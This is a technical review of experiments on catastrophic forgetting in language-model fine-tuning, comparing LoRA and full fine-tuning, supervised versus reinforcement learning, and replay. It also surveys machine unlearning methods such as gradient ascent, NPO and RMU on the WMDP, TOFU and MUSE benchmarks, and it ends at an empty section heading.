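In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) used both methods to fine-tune RoBERTa-base, a small older language model, on six classification tasks. The two methods reached equivalent accuracy, but full fine-tuning did more damage to the model's predictions on its pretraining text in every task, so LoRA's better retention on these tasks did not come from learning less.

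To find the cause, Shuttleworth and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple components. Each component detects one input direction, produces one output direction, and has a strength called its singular value. Full fine-tuning left the strongest components nearly unchanged. LoRA added strong components whose direction was unlike that of any original component, which they named intruder dimensions. An intruder can still be made entirely of original directions. For example, an equal mixture of 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each of them.

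Models with more intruders forgot more. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.97 across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates, but only 0.59 for Llama-2-7B. LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, but at high learning rates it forgot more. Fixing α at 8 instead of raising it with the rank gave the same accuracy on the new task but caused much more forgetting. When the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, intruders accumulated and LoRA lost earlier abilities faster than full fine-tuning did.

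Intruders and forgetting could be correlated because harder training causes both. To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues multiplied the strength of the strongest intruder in each matrix by a factor between 0 and 1 and left the other components unchanged. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics with rank 256, a factor of 0.3 removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. At least a third of the forgetting in that model was therefore unnecessary for the new skill. Weakening original components of similar strength made forgetting worse.

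The square law for interpolation can't explain this result by itself, because weakening other components by the same method had the opposite effect. The result doesn't show whether LoRA could have avoided the damage during training, or whether intruders help a model learn and are no longer needed only once training ends.

### Choosing the directions

If a few directions cause much of the forgetting, the choice of directions should matter more than their number. *Least but not Last* (2026) supports this with versions of LoRA that start from different components of the original matrix. On one benchmark, plain LoRA and full fine-tuning both reached about 92.9% accuracy, but LoRA forgot more (6.62 against 5.30 on the study's measure). PiSSA, which starts from the strongest components, scored 4.55 for forgetting. Versions that start from intermediate components, or from the weakest ones as MiLoRA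 does, scored about 2.1. All of these versions were slightly more accurate than plain LoRA, so they didn't forget less by learning less. On a second benchmark, plain LoRA learned more than full fine-tuning and forgot less, which is another reason not to rank the two methods in general.

Another approach lets the weights move in any direction but penalizes movement in some directions. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds a penalty based on estimated curvature to LoRA's weights, much as elastic weight consolidation does for a whole network. It preserved about 4 points more of the original ability than plain LoRA. Stronger penalties preserved more but led to less or slower learning, so part of their benefit reflects the usual trade-off between learning and forgetting.

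Singular value fine-tuning (SVF) fixes the directions of a matrix's existing components and trains only their strengths, which comes to 4,096 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The resulting change can still have a rank of 4,096, because training can strengthen or weaken every component. LoRA instead limits the number of directions in the change but lets training choose them.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning*, compared LoRA and SVF on Llama3-8B. They trained the original model separately on each of eight tasks, including financial classification, meeting summaries and Python completion, with 1,000 examples per task. Performance on GSM8K dropped by very different amounts depending on the task after LoRA training at rank 8, but was much steadier after SVF training. They conclude that capping the rank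 doesn't by itself control forgetting.

That conclusion follows from the LoRA runs alone, since they all used the same rank. The comparison with SVF is much weaker evidence. SVF did worse on the new tasks, so its steadiness may partly reflect how little it learned. LoRA also changed only two kinds of attention matrix, while SVF changed every linear layer.

A second experiment by Wang and colleagues deals with the objection more directly. Their own method trains the strengths of all components but lets only selected components change direction. It selects them partly by a cost score, which estimates how far changing a component would shift the layer's output on general text. To test the score, they let the same number of components change direction in each layer, but drew them from the high, middle or low end of the cost range. Llama3-8B then learned the eight tasks in turn:

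| Components free to change direction | Average score on each task just after learning it | GSM8K after all eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| High cost | 36.6 | 2.7% |
| Middle cost | 48.9 | 44.1% |
| Low cost | 51.3 | 51.4% |

The low-cost group learned the most and retained the most, the opposite of what the objection implies. The high-cost result looks more like a general breakdown than a trade-off, so the comparison between the middle and low groups is more informative. That comparison comes from one model and one order of tasks. One-third of the general text used for the scores was Python code, which may have helped protect the coding ability that the researchers tested alongside GSM8K.

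The same study shows that, at a fixed rank, it matters which weights are changed. Extending PiSSA from two kinds of attention matrix to all linear layers cut GSM8K performance from 39.4% to 3.6%, and the average final score on the new tasks fell too. For MiLoRA, the same extension lowered GSM8K only from 45.5% to 41.6%.

### Attention and feed-forward modules

A language model's layers contain two main kinds of module, attention and feed-forward. Attention moves information between tokens. Its query and key weights determine which earlier tokens a token draws on, and its value and output weights determine what information it takes from them. Feed-forward modules then process each token separately. Developers can fine-tune one of these groups of weights and freeze the rest.

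In *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured learning and retention separately for each group of weights. They first trained a transformer with 25 million weights to memorize random sequences of tokens and to search graphs breadth-first. They then taught it to search depth-first, updating one group at a time. Because the sequences were random, the model could not reconstruct them from general patterns, and the researchers could measure in bits how much it still remembered.

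The query-key and value-output groups contain the same number of weights, and training either group brought the model to about 91% accuracy on the new search skill. Yet the model kept 54% of its memorized information after query-key training and only 19% after value-output training. After training of the feed-forward modules, the model reached 90.5% accuracy and kept 28% of its memorized information.

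To investigate the cause, Peng and colleagues took a model that had only memorized sequences and reset one group of its weights to random values. They then retrained the whole model on a tenth of the sequences and tested it on the rest. When the set of sequences was small, the model recovered 42% of the rest after a query-key reset, 35% after a value-output reset, and none after a feed-forward reset. The feed-forward modules apparently stored most of the information, while attention gave access to it. So changing value-output weights can make a model lose knowledge stored in other weights.

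The pattern largely carried over to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion weights. Peng and colleagues trained it to predict the output of short programs and checked which factual questions it could still answer. Query-key training reached 29.4% accuracy on the programs and kept 67.2% of the factual answers. Value-output training reached 29.2% and kept 33.0%, while feed-forward training reached only 21.1% and kept 6.8%. Full fine-tuning did no better on the programs than query-key training and kept 4.6%. The researchers used one peak learning rate throughout, and a lower one might have improved the results of full fine-tuning. This matters less for the comparison between the two attention groups, which learned the task about equally well.

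However, query-key training suits only some kinds of learning, and a developer who used it to protect old facts could add very few new ones. When Peng and colleagues tried to teach the same model roughly 15,000 new facts, feed-forward training reached 92.2% recall, close to the 93.7% of full fine-tuning, while value-output training reached 30.0% and query-key training 1.0%.

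## Experiments that vary the training data and the objective

A developer can leave all the weights free to change and instead alter what the model learns from. The training answers can come from people, another model or the model itself, and the developer can mix in earlier training data. In one comparison below, a model that imitated given answers lost 38.5 points on other tests, while a model that learned from its own answers lost none.

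### Imitation and reinforcement

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with finished answers, raising the probability of each token in those answers. People or another model write the answers, which usually stay the same during training. Training pushes the model towards the given answer even if the model would have solved the problem in a different but equally good way.

In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it writes during training. (The "policy" is the model's current probabilities of giving each answer.) A program samples several answers to each prompt and rewards them, often with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In its simplest version, GRPO, the algorithm used in most of the experiments below, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If one answer in four is correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct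 answer gets a value of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Training raises the probability of answers with positive values and lowers the probability of those with negative values. The model then writes new answers with its updated weights.

### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much models forget under the two methods. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion weights, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They also fine-tuned OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion weights, to pick up a can in a simulator. Both methods used the same prompts. For supervised training, DeepSeek R1 wrote the mathematics answers and GPT-4o the chemistry answers, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. Reinforcement learning used only a reward for success, with no KL penalty.

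Six tests of common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and coding measured forgetting in the language models. For the robot model, the test was opening and closing drawers.

To compare the methods at equal new-task accuracy, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. For each method, they then fitted a curve of old-task score against new-task accuracy, using only the models within 2 points of the method's best old-task score at each level of new-task accuracy. This answers the objection that reinforcement learning forgets less because it learns less.

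Models trained with reinforcement learning kept their old abilities almost unchanged as accuracy on the new task rose. With supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, even small gains came with a sharp drop in old abilities. On chemistry and tool use, supervised models kept some of their old abilities at moderate accuracy but lost them quickly as accuracy rose further. The study plots these losses but doesn't give their size in points. Supervised training on chemistry led to the same trade-off in versions with 7 billion and 14 billion weights, although the larger models started with better general abilities.

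The models also differed internally. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how supervised and reinforcement-learning models with similar accuracy on the new task represented random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a measure of similarity to the original model, where 1 means identical, the reinforcement-learning model scored 0.94 and the supervised model 0.56. The paragraphs were unrelated to the new task, so supervised training had changed more than the model's answers to the training prompts.

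### Two solutions to one task

According to Shenfeld and colleagues, the difference arises because many tasks have several good solutions. They argue that reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model, whereas supervised training moves the model to whichever solution the training answers contain.

Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and B and C are both correct. If every supervised example gives C as the answer, a model that imitates the examples perfectly gives C a probability of 1. Under reinforcement learning, the model initially samples B three times as often as C and gets the same reward for both. If training removes A and keeps B and C in proportion, B's probability becomes 0.75 and C's becomes 0.25.

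Both new models are always right, but they differ in their KL divergence from the old one. Weighted by the new model's probabilities, the second model's divergence is 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.3) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.1), or 0.92, which is the lowest possible for a model that is always correct. Moving all the probability to C gives a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or 2.30.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct solution with the lowest divergence. One condition is that each round of training fits the rewarded answers almost exactly, which ordinary gradient steps don't do. If the model had one adjustable score per answer, a step would raise B's score three times as much as C's, so B's probability would rise relative to C's. But even if B ended up with all the probability, the divergence would be only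 1.20. Shenfeld and colleagues also note that neural networks don't in general meet a second condition, about the set of distributions a model can represent.

To predict forgetting, they measure the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(old ‖ new), which uses the old model's probabilities as weights, and average it over prompts from the new task. In the example it is infinite for both solutions, because A's probability fell from 0.6 to zero. Language models don't normally give an answer a probability of exactly zero. If both models give A a probability of 0.01, and the imitating model also gives B 0.01, both are right 99% of the time. The divergence is then 2.09 for the model that keeps B and C in proportion and 3.25 for the one that imitates C.

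### How well the divergence predicts forgetting

Training hundreds of large models to convergence would have taken too much compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small version of the problem. They trained a three-layer network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 images of clothing. For the digits, any answer of the same parity was correct, so the network could label a picture of a 2 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then fine-tuned the network on digits alone and measured how well it still recognised clothing. One version of supervised fine-tuning labelled all even digits 0 and all odd digits 1. Another chose labels at random, using 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd digits.

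On the digits, forgetting plotted against KL(old ‖ new) fell on one curve for both supervised versions and reinforcement learning. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while KL divergence in the other direction explained 93%. Changes in activations explained at most 55%, and the sum of absolute weight changes explained 34%. Weight changes weighted by Fisher information, as in elastic weight consolidation, explained 58%.

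Divergence and forgetting could still correlate closely because harder training increases both. To test this further, Shenfeld and colleagues chose the supervised labels that would keep a perfectly accurate network as close as possible to the original in KL divergence. Training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. A network given supervised training on answers from another network that had already gone through reinforcement learning matched that network on both tasks. Whether imitation is harmful therefore depends on which answers the model imitates.

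For the language models, the quadratic fit explained 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noisy estimates, and say they don't know why a shift on the new task should damage old abilities. The second-order theory suggests a partial answer, which is that divergence on new prompts can indicate damage to old abilities if both are sensitive to similar directions of weight change, though they need not be.

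### Replication and rival explanations

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same difference independently. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, and measured the average fall in accuracy on tasks left out of training, including mathematics and safety tests. A Llama model with 70 billion weights wrote the answers for supervised training. The table gives the losses for the larger models in percentage points, and a negative loss means an improvement.

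| Model and training task | Supervised: gain / loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain / loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instruction following | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
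| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

On general knowledge and arithmetic, GRPO learned about as much as supervised training or more, so less learning can't explain its smaller losses there. On instruction following, supervised training gained about 7 points more, so the two methods are not matched on that task. In another test, lowering the learning rate of supervised training tenfold reduced forgetting, but the model didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes through the data.

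GRPO differs from supervised training in where the answers come from, how it weights them, and its usual KL penalty. Chen and colleagues removed the penalty and found a similar balance of gains and losses, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. They also tried REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm. It produced smaller gains than GRPO on general knowledge and arithmetic but again caused no losses elsewhere. On instruction following, it caused larger losses than GRPO, 7.7 points for Llama and 2.9 for Qwen.

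Shenfeld and colleagues ran a similar test on chemistry. Reinforcement learning that used only correct answers behaved like full GRPO. SimPO, which also learns from wrong answers but takes all its examples from a fixed set, behaved like supervised training. Both studies therefore conclude that the benefit comes mainly from training on the model's own current answers. This counts against the explanation by Song Lai and colleagues, who attributed the benefit to how GRPO weights answers.

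Reinforcement learning may be unnecessary to limit forgetting if the training answers are recent enough. Chen and colleagues had Qwen models write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, then used the correct ones for supervised training. This matched or beat ordinary supervised training on the new task and caused little or no forgetting. Supervised training on answers saved from a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself.

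The 1-billion-weight Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks after supervised training on general knowledge questions, using answers the original model had generated only once. It lost 28.9 points when it imitated the larger Llama and 0.3 with GRPO. The 34.6-point loss is surprising, because correct answers from the original model follow exactly the rescaled probabilities in the example, so imitating them should lead to the solution nearest that model. But the researchers sampled only five answers per prompt and trained on them twice, so the model may have learned to reproduce those particular answers. Its divergence from the original was 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO.

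Chen and colleagues found KL divergence a weaker predictor of forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues did. Across all models, methods and tasks, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. This is partly because the values aren't comparable between models and tasks. GRPO training of the small Llama model on arithmetic produced a divergence of 70.6 and no loss on other tasks, while training a small Qwen model on its own initial answers to general knowledge questions produced a divergence of 3.0 and a loss of 14 points. Each estimate also came from only 100 examples. For the same model and task, GRPO always had a much lower divergence than supervised training and forgot less, but of the two kinds of supervised training, the one with the lower divergence often forgot more.

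Another explanation treats the model's answers as a mixture of an old and a new component. Supervised training minimises KL(target ‖ model), whereas reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(model ‖ target). In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, a model with a single bell curve forgot slightly more under reinforcement learning, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old component compared with 0.64 under supervised training. A model with two bell curves lost 0.12 under supervised training and almost nothing under reinforcement learning, which could move one curve to the new target and leave the other in place. When the new target was further away, the model began to forget under reinforcement learning too.

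*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* proves that in such a mixture the best solution under the second objective keeps the right share of probability on the old component, but the proof assumes that the target includes that component. A KL penalty provides such a target and a reward for success alone doesn't, yet models trained with GRPO without the penalty usually forgot just as little.

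### When on-policy training forgets

In most of these experiments, a model learned a single task. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, on five tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, geometry, visual puzzles and financial charts. They chose datasets from 2025 because older ones may already have been in the model's pretraining data, which would make forgetting look milder. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

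| Method | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on the new task | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| GSPO, a newer reinforcement-learning algorithm | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| CPO, the study's own method | 69.7 | 67.3 |

Models trained with GRPO and GSPO forgot less than those trained with supervised learning, but their average losses were still large, at 11 and 14 points. On eleven broader tests, the original model averaged 59.5%. The average fell to 44.9% after supervised training, 53.1% after GRPO and 50.9% after GSPO. The longer sequence may explain as much of the difference from earlier studies as the newer data does.

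Luo and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how the model's answers to old prompts change, so divergence on the new task is the wrong quantity to control. They prove that the average loss of reward on an old task is at most B × √(H × D/2), where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL(old ‖ new) per token on old prompts. For answers of up to 100 tokens with a reward of 0 or 1, a D of 0.0002 limits the loss to 10 percentage points. A D of 0.02 raises the limit to 100 points, which is already the largest possible loss.

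This argument weakens the case for new-task divergence as a general predictor, but part of the criticism of *RL's Razor* is mistaken. Luo and colleagues describe that study as crediting GRPO's KL penalty, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language models without that penalty and used the divergence as a measurement.

CPO needs no old data. After each task, it marks the weights in each matrix that moved most, then penalises the absolute size of any later change to them. This assumes that weights which moved a lot are important for the task just learned. Final accuracy was 56.2% when a random set of weights was marked instead, about the same as for GSPO, and 57.4% when the weights that moved most were marked but the penalty was squared. All these versions learned new tasks about equally well, so the benefit depended on both the choice of weights and the form of the penalty.

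Self-distillation also trains on the model's own answers, but it uses more than a reward for the whole answer. The same model acts as teacher and student. The teacher sees extra information, such as feedback, while the student sees only the question and writes an answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities at every token towards the teacher's. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a version based on demonstrations taught new skills and preserved old ones. The paper tests SDPO, a version based on feedback, against GRPO on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order.

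SDPO learned faster than GRPO. With a frozen teacher, it reached 56.4% on competition mathematics after the first task, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. After all four tasks, its score had fallen to 34.4%, close to the original model's 32.7%, and its tool-use score was only 9.9%. It also scored below the original model on logic and general knowledge, so it lost more than its early gains. When the teacher instead moved 5% of the way towards the student at every step, SDPO's scores fell to nearly zero after the third task. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

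Wang and colleagues point out that on-policy sampling determines which partial answers the model trains on, while the objective determines what it learns to write next. Because SDPO sets a target for every token, it can reinforce formatting habits and mistakes many times in one answer. If the teacher also changes, those mistakes enter the next set of targets. When the model trained on mathematics alone, refreshing the teacher only every ten steps raised the competition score from 34.4% to 55.0%, with about the same total movement.

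After SDPO training on a single task, scores fell most on tests moderately similar to the training data, while scores on very similar and very different tests mostly improved. Similarly, in the linear theory, intermediate angles between tasks cause the most forgetting.

### Replay

Replay mixes old material, either stored data or text the model generates, into training on a new task, and can be used with any training objective. Marek and colleagues, whose May 2026 work on model capacity and KL penalties was discussed earlier, add a replay loss, weighted by λ, to the new task's loss. The replay loss can either reward correct prediction of the old text or penalise KL divergence from a frozen copy of the model. On self-generated text, both versions have the same gradient on average, but the KL version is less noisy because it uses the frozen copy's probabilities for all possible next tokens.

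In their simplest test, a model with 2 million weights was trained on adding, reversing and sorting digits, then on addition modulo 1,000. With plain training, it lost its accuracy on earlier tasks. It lost none when it generated examples of the earlier tasks before learning each new one and trained on those as well.

A second test used a model with 205 million weights, pretrained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of mathematics. A KL penalty with λ set to 10 almost eliminated forgetting, and self-generated text worked as well as the real pretraining text. Training the model to predict the old text instead was only slightly less effective. LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. But every method used the same low learning rate, and LoRA usually needs one about ten times higher, so the comparison probably understates how much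 LoRA can learn.

By default, Marek and colleagues used one replayed sequence for every four new ones. Because they averaged the new and old losses separately and set λ to 10, each replayed sequence counted 40 times as much as a new one. A developer who copied the one-to-four ratio but weighted every sequence equally would get much weaker protection.

Replay can also save training time. To make their runs comparable, Marek and colleagues trained small English models until each reached the same loss on Spanish. Without replay, a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but required more steps. At low rates, halving the rate doubled the number of steps without reducing forgetting further. With replay, models trained at a high rate reached the same Spanish loss quickly and with little forgetting.

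Replay is harder with instruction-tuned models, because developers rarely publish the pretraining data and the models are normally prompted with a user's question. When Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that starts a text, it produced passages resembling pretraining data, including research abstracts, stories and code. They fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and tested it on science and general knowledge. A KL penalty on the generated passages almost eliminated forgetting, as did the same penalty on pretraining data from another model, OLMo 3. But training the model to predict the OLMo 3 text caused more forgetting than no replay, possibly because the model had to learn a second new distribution.

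Marek and colleagues found that larger models forgot less, while Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off across supervised models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. These results may not conflict, because the studies compared models differently. Marek and colleagues compared models with equal pretraining loss, so the larger ones had trained on less text and had more spare capacity. The Qwen models in Shenfeld and colleagues' study started with different levels of general ability, so that comparison didn't isolate capacity. In Marek and colleagues' tests, replay reduced forgetting by much more than a larger model did.

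It is harder to say how little replay is enough. Marek and colleagues mainly vary λ and the learning rate, so their results don't establish a minimum share of old data. Among the studies they cite, Louis Bethune and colleagues (2025) fitted scaling laws for forgetting when developers add pretraining data to fine-tuning, and Suhas Kotha and Percy Liang (2026) found that replaying pretraining data can help a model learn the new task from fewer examples. Others found that too much replay limits new learning.

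## Experiments on removing knowledge from dense models

Most unlearning methods combine removal with a form of replay on the retain set. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the common objective as a single loss with two terms:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model loses knowledge of the forget set, and the retain loss rises if the model gets worse on the retain set or drifts from its original behaviour there. The weight λ sets the trade-off between removal and damage. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss, which also determines whether training has a natural stopping point.

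### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Ordinary training lowers −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. Gradient ascent reverses the sign:

forget loss = average of ln p over the forget set

This loss has no minimum. It is −4.6 when p is 0.01 and −13.8 when p is one in a million, and it keeps falling as p approaches zero.

The steps of gradient ascent also don't shrink as training continues. Suppose a model chooses between two answers by a single score z, so that the probability of the unwanted answer is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The gradient of ln p with respect to z is then 1 − p. This is only 0.1 when p is 90%, but it rises to 0.99 when p has dropped to 1%, and it stays close to 1 however long training continues. The gradient is therefore largest after the knowledge has stopped showing in the model's answers, and each further step changes weights that other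 abilities share.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, used gradient ascent alone to remove a model's knowledge of some of the invented biographies in TOFU, a benchmark described below. The model briefly became more like one that had never seen those biographies, then less like it. Its utility quickly fell to zero and it began to write gibberish, an outcome the paper calls catastrophic collapse.

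Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

total loss = average of ln p on the forget set − λ × average of ln p on the retain set

The second term counteracts the damage, but the first can still fall without limit. In practice, the two terms need careful balancing. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) uses a weight of 1 on the forget term to remove news articles and 0.01 to remove novels.

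### Negative preference optimization

Preference optimization normally trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats each forget example as a rejected answer and does without the preferred one. If r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, then:

forget loss = (2/β) × average of ln(1 + r^β)

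This loss can't fall below zero. Differentiating it gives the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

weight = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so the weight is 1 and NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. With β = 1, the weight falls to 0.18 when the answer is ten times less likely than at the start, and to 0.02 when it is a hundred times less likely. Examples the model has already unlearned therefore have little effect on the update.

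The setting β controls how quickly this happens. With β = 0.1, an answer that has become a hundred times less likely still has a weight of 0.77. As β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. The answer's length also matters, because r compares the probabilities of whole answers. If each token's probability falls by a quarter in a 100-token passage, the weight drops to 0.11 at β = 0.1. The variant SimNPO removes this dependence by dividing the log-probability by the answer's length, and it also drops the comparison with the original model.

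NPO slows the drift but does not stop it. Zhang and colleagues show in theory that it approaches collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. With a retain loss added, NPO gave the first reasonable results at removing half of TOFU's biographies, whereas earlier methods struggled to remove a tenth.

### Representation misdirection

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), at first under the name CUT. It works on a token's activations h at one chosen layer instead of on the model's answers. In the form given by *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), a program draws a random direction u of length 1 before training and keeps it fixed. The two losses are:

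forget loss = average of ‖h − c·u‖² over tokens in the forget set

retain loss = average of ‖h − h₀‖² over tokens in the retain set

Here c is a chosen length and h₀ is the activation in a frozen copy of the original model. The forget loss moves the activations of all forget-set tokens towards the same point. Later layers then receive nearly the same vector whichever hazardous question a user asks, so they have little information to compute an answer from. The gradient shrinks to zero as h reaches the target, so RMU has a stopping point, which gradient ascent lacks.

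The retain loss is a soft constraint on representation drift. RMU normally updates a few feed-forward layers and doesn't change any layer after the one where it computes the loss. So if the activations at that layer stay the same on a retained text, the output does too.

Harmless subjects related to the hazardous one are harder to protect. If a harmless question and a hazardous one produce identical activations before the updated layers, training changes their later activations in the same way. Let c·u be the random target, h₀ the original activation, and λ the weight on the penalty for moving away from h₀. The combined loss is lowest at (c·u + λh₀)/(1 + λ). Raising λ from 1 to 4 moves the activation a fifth of the way to the target instead of half, which does less damage to the model's answer to the harmless question but leaves more of the hazardous knowledge in place.

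*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing all features alike, including those shared with harmless knowledge. The direction of the push can also affect the model's behaviour. When *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random direction with one associated with truthful statements, two models with 7 billion weights each scored higher on a truthfulness test after unlearning.

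### WMDP, TOFU and MUSE

Three benchmarks supply most of the evidence on these methods.

| Benchmark | Knowledge to remove | Knowledge to keep | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security | general knowledge and conversation | about 25% on four-option questions |
| TOFU | biographies of some of 200 invented authors | the other authors and general abilities | a model fine-tuned without those authors |
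| MUSE | the Harry Potter novels, or a set of BBC news articles | a fan encyclopedia about the novels, or other BBC articles | a model trained without the texts |

WMDP contains several thousand questions written by academics and technical consultants. Publishing the most dangerous facts would be a hazard, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to those facts, lies close to them or forms part of them. Li and colleagues expect a model that fails these questions to lack the more dangerous knowledge. They don't claim the reverse, because a model that passes may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan. They check what the model has kept with MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

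A model without the relevant knowledge will score about 25% on four-option questions by guessing. A score far below 25% would be suspicious, since consistently avoiding right answers requires recognising them. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that the biology part has 1,273 questions, so a score near 25% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and scores of 25% and 27% are hard to tell apart. A broken model that always answers "D" will also score about 25% if the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters.

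TOFU and MUSE test the removal of particular texts rather than a field of knowledge. Researchers first fine-tune a model on the texts to ensure it knows them, then try to remove some. In TOFU, the usual task is to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Fan and colleagues found that the initial fine-tuning substantially lowered scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, before any unlearning began. A utility score measured after unlearning therefore combines damage from the fine-tuning and the unlearning, which is one reason they chose WMDP for their main comparison.

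### Multiple choice against open answers

Fan and colleagues compared 12 methods for removing knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The forget set was text about biological hazards, and the retain set was general Wikipedia text. They ran each method for 125 steps of four examples and searched over learning rates and values of λ. The study first appeared in October 2025 and is due at a conference in February 2027.

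They asked the WMDP questions both in the usual four-option form and as open questions. A second model judged whether each open answer implied the correct one. The original model's answers did so 70% of the time, compared with 3% after gradient difference, 2% after NPO, 16% after RMU, and 24% after preference optimization that trained the model to favour refusals over the original answers. The margins of error were at most 3 points, and two other judges gave a similar ranking.

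The low score that seems to favour NPO partly reflects broken output. On one sample question, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string and the RMU model wrote an unrelated phrase, though both had chosen the same wrong letter when the question had four options. Fan and colleagues also found that NPO had pushed the model's scores for the letters A to D down to similarly low values, and that the highest-scoring tokens were now malformed text. RMU had kept a pattern closer to the original model's but changed the ranking of the four options.

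The difference is clearest on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model on which the two methods removed similar amounts:

| Test | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, four options (lower is better) | 36% | 32% |
| WMDP, open answers (lower is better) | 28% | 34% |
| MMLU, four options | 72% | 76% |
| MathQA, multiple choice | 51% | 53% |
| GSM8K, written solutions | 0% | 90% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 14% | 45% |

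NPO destroyed the model's ability to write out a solution, which a utility check based only on MMLU and MathQA would not have detected. It also left WMDP accuracy 11 points above chance, so the removal was incomplete despite the severe damage to the model.

On Llama, NPO and RMU differed even on multiple choice. NPO scored 28% on WMDP and 46% on MMLU, while RMU scored 27% and 60%. This nearly matched comparison fits poorly with the study's general conclusion that the two families of methods keep similar multiple-choice utility.

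Fan and colleagues also varied the settings of three methods to plot how much each removed against how much utility it kept. RMU removed more than SimNPO wherever utility stayed reasonable, while SimNPO could remove more overall with a greater loss of utility. They didn't include NPO in this comparison, and their search for its settings covered only β values from 0.01 to 0.1. Tang and Khanna, who used 0.4 on TOFU, note that smaller values make NPO behave more like gradient difference, so a better-tuned NPO might do less harm.

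The same two methods compare differently on the MUSE benchmark. When Fan and colleagues used NPO to remove the Harry Potter novels, the model scored 2.1 out of 100 on questions about the novels and 55.3 on the material to keep. With RMU, it scored 24.4 and 59.6. In Tang and Khanna's runs on the same benchmark, the model scored 20.3 on the novels and 52.3 on the retained material after NPO. The two versions of NPO thus differ by 18 points on the novels, which is as large as many of the differences reported between methods.

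### Training on false answers

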